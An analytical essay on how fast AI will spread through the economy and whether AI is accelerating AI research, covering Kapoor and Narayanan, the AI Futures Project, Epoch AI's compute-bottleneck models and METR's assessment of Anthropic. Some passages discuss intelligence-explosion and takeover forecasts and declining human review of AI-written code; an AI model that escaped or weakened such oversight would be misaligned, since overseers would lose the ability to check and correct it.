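DeepMind's AlphaZero played chess against itself and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving and so produced better data for the next version. That loop took more than two decades, because a car can't crash a million times to learn. Kapoor and Narayanan call the underlying problem the "capability-reliability gap". They think it also holds back AI agents that book travel or answer customers. These agents' mistakes are less serious than a car's, but they still do harm.

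An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time. Unless it could catch its own errors, it would need to make about one-fiftieth as many mistakes per step to complete 99% of such tasks.

The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect an infection. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because simple models are easier to check.

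Organisations also have a lot of unwritten knowledge, which AI often has to learn on the job. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy can stop one company's AI from learning from another's, so the same slow learning may have to happen many times.

### Why benchmarks mislead

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but practising law doesn't consist of answering exam questions. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because each request has a right answer. Drafting a court filing is much harder to score because good lawyers disagree about strategy, but automating it would change the profession far more. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work. Redwood Research later found that AI does far better on easily checked software tasks, which fits this conclusion well.

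Demonstrations can mislead too. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines. They added that nobody could tell whether the agents had copied existing work, because Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck.

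They would rather see trials in which professionals use a product in realistic conditions. When they wrote the essay, such trials usually found modest benefits, with AI helping workers more often than replacing them.

### The electrification precedent

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* puts the delay between the invention of electric motors and the transformation of factories at about 50 years.

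Factory owners had practical reasons for adopting electricity slowly. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a central shaft, and the machines stood in line along it. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the flow of work. Workers in the new factories had more autonomy, so owners also had to change how they hired and trained people. Industries had to find the best arrangement by experiment.

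Kapoor and Narayanan think AI is at an early point in a similar process. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. By the same study's estimate, AI had raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, or 25% for each hour in which people used it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working hours to raise productivity across the economy by 10%.

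However, both numbers could rise quickly, and electricity may be a poor guide. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, compares AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread widely within years. Companies don't have to buy new machinery to use a chatbot. But the delay with electricity came largely from working out how to reorganise production, and companies using AI still have to do that.

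### Ding on countries and Epoch AI on research

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology benefits the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, which is often not the country that leads in inventing it. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economic power by spreading machine tools across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, while the United States did more to spread computers through its economy. In both cases, Ding gives much of the credit to American institutions that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

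Kapoor and Narayanan, who cite Ding as an influence, draw a similar lesson for AI. They argue that if AI's benefits take decades to arrive, a lead of a few months in building models hardly matters. That would be wrong if the leading country could use its models to build better ones and keep pulling ahead, as in *AI 2027*.

The research institute Epoch AI reaches a related conclusion in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which argues that automating ordinary work should be worth far more than automating research. It starts with American output per hour of work, which grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of this and public research for about as much again, so together they made up only about a fifth of the growth. Half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management,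 learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. American companies and institutions also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

Epoch AI also doubts that AI will automate research first. It looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, just one of which was among the five most important. By the time AI could handle the other eight, such as preparing tissue samples, it should also be able to do many ordinary jobs.

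AI research involves fewer test tubes, so Epoch AI needs a separate argument there, which rests on the limited supply of computing power for experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that research labour, L, and experiments, K, matter equally, and that progress, Y, follows the standard formula

Y = [½L^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

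Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure held for AI research, even unlimited research labour would speed up progress only about fivefold with a fixed supply of experiments. If σ is 1 or more, there is no such ceiling. Epoch AI admits that nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

Epoch AI agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that broad use matters most, but disagrees that change will be slow. It thinks broad automation could eventually make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does today, and expects waves of job losses to make AI's effects obvious to everyone before then. So far AI has advanced further in software and mathematics than in most ordinary jobs. This counts somewhat against the order Epoch AI expected, but has little bearing on which kind of automation will be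 worth more.

### Who drives progress on this view

Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that people thinking about AI's future focus too much on AI companies and too little on the other companies that will deploy AI. Frontier developers supply the models but don't control most of the later steps.

Application makers have to turn an unreliable model into something people can trust. AI code editors such as Cursor succeeded partly because they let programmers check the AI's work at different levels of detail. Workers then discover what the products are good for, and managers decide whether to reorganise around them. Regulators, professional associations and standards bodies help decide how much evidence of safety is enough. They can also delay a technology's adoption long after it works. American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

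AI companies are doing more of this work themselves. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they help farmers get personalised advice on pesticides. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as a sign that companies can't count on a better model to remove the obstacles to adoption.

On this view, a forecaster learns more from whether hospitals and law firms change how they work than from the next model. Governments can also affect the date of transformation by funding training, opening up public data or rewriting rules. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore give no date and write no scenarios. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025.

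### The AI Futures Project's reply

The *AI 2027* team replied in summer 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project. Its main objection to the argument about adoption is that Kapoor and Narayanan look at the most cautious users, while the boldest will set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. An AI system that works through conversation can fit into a job much as a human assistant does, with less need to redesign the job around it.

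The AI Futures Project also thinks that only a few adopters matter much: the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies can use a new model as soon as it works, without a regulator's approval. If that use is enough to start an intelligence explosion, slow adoption in hospitals and factories won't prevent it.

The explosion could then weaken the remaining barriers. A superintelligent AI could show officials how to cut red tape and help companies retrofit factories. It could also learn from much less experience. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't have to take the two decades that self-driving cars needed. The AI Futures Project argues that the supposed speed limit depends on assuming AI will never learn as efficiently as people do.

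This is a good answer to the argument from self-driving cars, but it is less convincing where the delay has nothing to do with learning. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes about five years, however clever the researchers are, unless they find a reliable early sign that it works. Changing a law requires legislators to agree. AI could draft the law and argue persuasively for it, but people who feared AI would have reason to resist.

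The point about bold users is also stronger in some industries than in others. A software company that adopts AI early can take customers from slower rivals, while a hospital that does so may face lawsuits. AI companies have strong competitors and few outside constraints, so they are the most likely to adopt AI quickly, as the AI Futures Project says.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that slow adoption reveals more about institutions than about AI, and that a slow change can still be unlike any before it. Its main example is chess. The former world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human working with a computer would beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer added anything.

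Kapoor and Narayanan think few jobs are like chess, where raw speed matters so much. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why human ability should be the limit of what is possible in such fields.

### The authors' answers

In their September 2025 guide, Kapoor and Narayanan replied that people often confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new feature overnight, but diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. They say that ChatGPT reached 100 million users quickly mostly because people were curious, and that it then took about another year to reach 200 million.

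They also looked more closely at doctors' use of AI. An American Medical Association survey had found that a majority used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is hard to reconcile with the 76% in the AI Futures Project's study, although the two surveys used different questions. Neither measured how often doctors changed a treatment because of the AI's answer.

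Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI can't remove many of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits lie outside the AI. For example, an AI can't fully replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run experiments on people, which they think society should refuse to do. This makes their forecast partly a recommendation. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They have also worked with the *AI 2027* authors on a joint statement of where they agree.

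In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had agreed with them about AI's effect on jobs. Growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. But Thompson thought that AI's risks in areas such as hacking and biology called for extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that slow diffusion gives no protection against these risks, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They argue instead that society can strengthen its defences without restricting which models companies release.

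### Users, revenue and prices

More than a billion people now use AI. Revenue is better evidence that people find it useful, and the leading AI company's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. The AI Futures Project can cite these figures in its favour, since no earlier technology that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss attracted paying users so quickly.

Prices are falling quickly too. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that, on five benchmarks, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. The price of electricity never fell that fast. Lower prices remove one obstacle to adoption, but companies still have to work out what to do with AI.

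The uptake of reasoning models supports both sides. In summer 2025, almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users chose one on a given day. Narayanan used this to show how far habits lag behind capabilities. OpenAI then removed much of this barrier with one product update. GPT-5 selected the right model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose sharply.

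### What happened when a company told its engineers to double their output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on adoption inside a company. In June 2025 a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are accepted sets of code changes. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

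He and his colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among co-workers whose use of AI had not changed. This removes trends that affected everyone, but the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

The company nearly reached its target in the tenth month. Output hardly changed when the order came out, but a developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising as they gained experience. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the new pull requests were larger than the old ones. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

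The AI Futures Project can point out that ten months is much shorter than the 40 years electricity took. But the company was close to an ideal case, with enthusiastic leaders and no limit on spending, and He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. An earlier trial by METR found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 19%.

Several details closely resemble Kapoor and Narayanan's account of diffusion. Experience with the tools seems to have mattered more than new models, since the gains were not clearly larger after any of three major model releases. However, the data don't record which model each developer used. Gains were also concentrated in newer code, with hardly any in the oldest, much as the benefits of electrification went to factories designed around electric power.

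The extra output also moved the bottleneck to review, where each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there is no sign yet that quality fell.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader sample of public AI projects from 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappears when the analysis adjusts for who contributed the code. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who appear to automate most heavily, the review rate fell from about 50% in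 early 2024 to under 30%.

These findings can support either side. Kapoor and Narayanan would say that human attention has become the next limit on the pace. The AI Futures Project could answer that the company in He and colleagues' study largely got around this limit within months by letting AI do the reviewing. Faults that would show whether this was safe may take years to appear.

### From more code to a larger economy

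More code doesn't necessarily mean more software that people want. He and colleagues describe the number of pull requests as only a proxy for productivity.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how a large gain in coding can shrink before it reaches customers. Suppose coding makes up a share *f* of the work behind a software release, AI makes coding three times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

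1 / (1 − f + f/3).

If coding is 40% of the work, making it three times as fast raises the number of releases by only about 36%. Even instant coding would raise it by only 67%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and get it to customers. The AI Futures Project would dispute the assumption that these other tasks take as long as before, since it expects AI to take them over too.

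The economy-wide evidence so far favours Kapoor and Narayanan's view. Even Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, concluded in May 2026 that the figures on growth and jobs were consistent with a normal general-purpose technology.

Official statistics may miss some of AI's contribution to economic growth. Epoch AI calculates that they have understated annual US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. It thinks the gap could reach two points by 2028. But that income comes from selling chips to AI companies, so counting it would do little to show that the rest of the economy has become more productive.

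Kapoor and Narayanan would expect ordinary growth figures at this stage, but so would the AI Futures Project. In *AI 2027*, the decisive changes happen inside one company before most other businesses have time to adapt. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing therefore bears more directly on the AI Futures Project's forecast than GDP does. If Anthropic's pace keeps rising while productivity elsewhere barely moves, Kapoor and Narayanan could be right about the economy until shortly before AI developed inside a few companies makes their forecast obsolete.

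## What drives progress, and whether AI is speeding it up

A few AI companies can pull away from the rest of the economy only if AI supplies whatever their research is short of. AI can do more and more of the researchers' work, but it can't supply the chips. An intelligence explosion therefore depends on how much researchers and chips each contribute to progress, and on how far extra researchers, human or automated, can make up for a shortage of chips.

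### Compute, algorithms, data and researchers

A model's abilities depend on how much compute went into its training and how well the company used it. To separate the two, researchers compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same score. In 2024, Epoch AI analysed more than 200 results from language models built between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, roughly a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Epoch AI also found that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year.

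Multiplying 2.8 by 4.5 gives growth in effective compute of about 13-fold a year. Because the two factors multiply, their shares come from their logarithms:

log 4.5 / (log 4.5 + log 2.8) ≈ 0.59.

On these figures, compute accounts for about 59% of progress and algorithms for 41%. But Epoch AI's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which puts compute's share between 47% and 72%.

This calculation doesn't give data or researchers a separate share. A company that chooses better training text gets more capability from the same compute, so the gain counts as algorithmic progress. Researchers contribute by finding the algorithms. The estimate measures how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of the gains from reinforcement learning and tool use.

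*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) questions what such estimates measure. A common estimate is that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and could explain less than a factor of 10. Other innovations, drawn from previous studies, added less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest came from switching from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, because the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute.

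Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the old one in a small training run, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In a run a million times as large, it is 128 times as efficient. A study of large models would attribute the whole 128-fold gain to algorithms, although a factor of 64 came from using more compute. If the next big idea also shows its advantage only in huge training runs, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might never discover how good it is.

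### What ten times the researchers would achieve

Suppose a company gets ten times as much research labour by automating it, but has no more compute for experiments. Let *L* be research labour and *K* experiment compute, both equal to 1 at the start. If the two can substitute for each other as in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal shares, a standard assumption in economics, the rate of algorithmic progress is

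Y = L^½ × K^½,

and ten times the labour makes progress √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. If labour and compute are strong complements, so that each is of little use without the other, a better formula is

Y = 2 / (1/L + 1/K).

Ten times the labour then gives 2 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.8, and no amount of labour can take progress above 2.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | Epoch AI's manufacturing figure (σ = 0.7) | Strong complements (σ = 0.5) |
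|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 3.7 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 5 | 2 |

As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution. The three columns differ a fair amount with ten times the labour, and imply quite different futures with a hundred times as much.

Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck is that labour and capital are complements in most industries where economists have measured them. In practice, too, a researcher whose AI writes the code for ten experiments in an afternoon may wait weeks for the chips to run them. Gundlach's results suggest that small experiments can miss the most valuable ideas, which would make the bottleneck worse.

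People who expect acceleration reply that researchers with better judgment about what to try learn more from the same chips, whereas an extra factory worker can't get much more out of the same machine. They add that AI can rewrite software so that those chips do more work.

Attempts to measure σ for AI research haven't settled the argument. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on four leading AI companies. In the basic model, compute and labour were good substitutes. When the paper accounted for frontier experiments needing more compute as AI models grow, the same data suggested that they were strong complements.

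### Measuring how much AI helps

METR ran the best-known experiment on whether AI speeds up work in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

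The slowdown finding is out of date, since those developers were using models from early 2025. Their misjudgement still matters because most later figures come from asking people how much AI helps them. METR's newer data, mentioned in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), pointed to a small uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. A few months later, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4.

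In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar complaints about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. In its review, it objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk.

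Counting output avoids the problem of self-reports but can overstate productivity gains, since a line of code may be worth very little. When Anthropic published the eightfold rise in code per engineer, it warned that the figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using its frontier AI rather than GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. This is a better question than asking for a multiple, because people find it easier to exaggerate a multiple than to say they would part with most of their colleagues.

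| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Time to finish real coding tasks | 19% slower with AI |
| METR's newer data, early 2026 | Developers' speed | 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast |
| Anthropic's staff survey, spring 2026 | Self-reported productivity | 4 times |
| Anthropic's code count, spring 2026 | Code per engineer | 8 times |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | Self-reported speed with the best internal model | 12 times |
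| OpenAI's researchers, autumn 2026 | What they would trade for newer AI | 30% of compute or 40% of headcount |

None of this measures how fast the companies' models are improving, because an engineer can write eight times as much code for a project that fails.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) first estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, then examined how much of the change was due to AI.

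Between mid-August and late October, a small METR team put in the work of two to three full-time employees inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

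Most of the team agreed on the estimate of about twice the historical pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the historical pace is Anthropic's own between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and jointly estimates test difficulty and model ability, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Its 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Different assumptions about test difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

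When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Its report gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's scores from before the acceleration may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

The result depends heavily on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that with only the public models, the data look much like a single jump when Anthropic built Mythos. The unreleased models continue the faster trend after the jump. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted quite well.

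METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but now tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

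METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and other key intermediate measures. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since a rival would benefit from knowing which training methods had worked, but outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

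METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety research and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this division.

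The investigation still gave the public information that Anthropic had not. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

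The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy refers to a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its filing to sell shares, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and had not seen the redacted evidence.

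### From a doubling of progress to tenfold uplift

Cotra also works out how much AI would have to be helping researchers. Let *c* be the contribution of training compute to the yearly growth of effective compute, and *a* the contribution of algorithms, both as logarithms. If overall progress doubles while training compute stays on trend, algorithms have to contribute 2(c + a) − c, or c + 2a. Dividing by *a* shows how much faster algorithmic progress must be:

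2 + c/a.

Algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast as before if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

Under the Cobb-Douglas assumption, researchers with a fixed supply of experiment compute must then work 4 to 9 times as fast, because labour must rise by the square of the speed-up. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. She compares this to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside.

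Her figure is close to the 12 in Anthropic's Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so the match shouldn't count for much.

With strong complements, the same calculation is impossible. Algorithmic progress could at most double, so if it had made up half of all progress, the overall pace could rise by no more than 50%. But Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI alone has raised the overall pace by 70%. If they are right, and experiment compute has stayed on trend, the right-hand column of the table above is wrong.

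In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, divides the feedback loop in AI progress into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. He has become much more confident about the first step and slightly more confident about the third. He thinks the evidence rules out the strong bottlenecks that some economists predicted at the second step, but says that a shortage of compute could still slow research later.

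Davidson now expects AI research to be automated much sooner than he used to, but he has only moderately raised his estimate of how likely an intelligence explosion is. He says it "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is already more than society can handle.

### How forecasters reacted

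Like Lifland and colleagues, other forecasters shortened their timelines after the report. Mowshowitz reports that AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He was surprised that people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. But some well-informed people had been far off. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

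Mowshowitz has a point, because METR's interviews and data came from Anthropic, whose claims people had doubted. But METR had no shares to sell, and it could compare what the staff said with the benchmark scores of models that outsiders had never seen. Its report is therefore good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but weaker evidence about the cause.

### Could more experiment compute explain it?

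Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind after noticing that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. He thinks experiment compute has almost certainly grown faster than its trend, because a company would be foolish not to give more chips to researchers who suddenly have more ideas to test.

His calculations use a model of Greenblatt's in which algorithmic progress is proportional to

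labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

If a company has twice the experiment compute that the trend would give it, its algorithmic progress is 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Since algorithms are only part of overall progress, overall progress is 1.24 times as fast, without any help from AI.

Tadepalli also tests what high estimates of uplift would imply. In this model, researchers who work seven times as fast speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 7^0.55, or 2.9. Losing 91% of Anthropic's experiment compute would slow it by about the same factor. Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its best AI or, by a similar calculation, prefer firing 98% of its researchers. He doubts that anyone at Anthropic would agree. The trade-offs that OpenAI's researchers would accept imply an uplift of only about 1.3, which would raise overall progress by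 10–12%.

OpenAI's question compared its newest AI with GPT-5.2, not with working unaided, so the 1.3 leaves out what GPT-5.2 already contributed and is not directly comparable with the 12 in Anthropic's polls. GPT-5.2 is still a good baseline for explaining the acceleration, because it came out soon after METR's faster period began. The main weakness is that the answers come from a different company, where AI may help less.

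Combining Tadepalli's two effects, an uplift of 1.3 and twice the usual experiment compute, gives an overall speed-up of about 1.4. That is well below METR's central estimate but equal to METR's figure with other developers included. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its experiment compute doubled relative to trend, but the company could probably have paid for the increase. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* points out that higher revenue means more money for compute, and puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year.

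Tadepalli goes further in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), arguing that if AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, the company should also multiply its experiment compute by *K*. Algorithmic progress then rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45, so 55% of the credit goes to labour and 45% to compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% reduces AI's share to 44%.

The argument assumes that each extra chip costs the same as the last. In practice, a company has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. Tadepalli accepts this, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary. He estimates that AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold each time compute doubled.

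It is also hard to divide the credit between AI labour and extra chips. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, the gain from those chips also depended on AI, and METR could reasonably attribute both gains to AI. The distinction matters more for predicting future progress, because copies of an AI researcher can multiply within months, while chips take years to design, manufacture and install. If half of this year's gain needed extra chips, next year's gain will need them too, and a feedback loop that runs on AI labour alone is less likely.

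Davidson's conclusion is open to the same objection. He thinks the evidence counts against strong bottlenecks because labour sped up while compute didn't. If experiment compute sped up as well, Anthropic has never tested what happens when only labour grows, and labour and compute could still be strong complements.

### Could Anthropic be catching up with OpenAI?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers the simpler explanation that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. On Epoch AI's public index, the best models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, by about the same factor, so each company has sped up once. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024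 change, because agents were too weak at the time.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It tested how well several curves, on four measures of capability, predicted results not used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Anthropic attributed the gains in Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, to human research. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI of the time had given them no significant help.

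This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress is still fast a year later. Unreleased models can show that the steeper trend has lasted, but nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts a lasting change. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for preferring AI as the explanation.

Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has recently caught up on public benchmarks, although its own results on automated research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI labour now decided who was ahead, the company with less of it should have fallen further behind. This is suggestive at best, because the leaders may have better unreleased models.

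### Whether faster AI research leads to general ability

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, AI that beats experts at everything might not follow quickly. Tadepalli's first objection to the forecast for 2027 is that METR studied only AI research. Many people with long timelines already accepted that AI might automate AI research. METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds about the step they doubt, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that dominates experts in law, biology or management. They doubt it because it could require data from those fields that nobody has collected.

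The AI Futures Project replied to Kapoor and Narayanan that AI could come to need far less data, and that reply would apply here too. It may be right, but it rests on an assumption about what AI research can achieve, which can't be tested with benchmark scores from Anthropic. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where AI has an unusual advantage. So the report supports the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 more strongly than any forecast of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

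### What data would settle it

The most useful missing number is Anthropic's experiment compute for each quarter since early 2024. If it stayed on trend while progress doubled, Tadepalli's explanation fails and the claim that bottlenecks are strong becomes very hard to defend. If it grew much faster than the trend, METR's 80% figure needs to be reconsidered. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs and how well people oversee it. The company has published a first snapshot and plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. A single snapshot can't show whether the trend changed, so the older figures are at least as important as the new ones.

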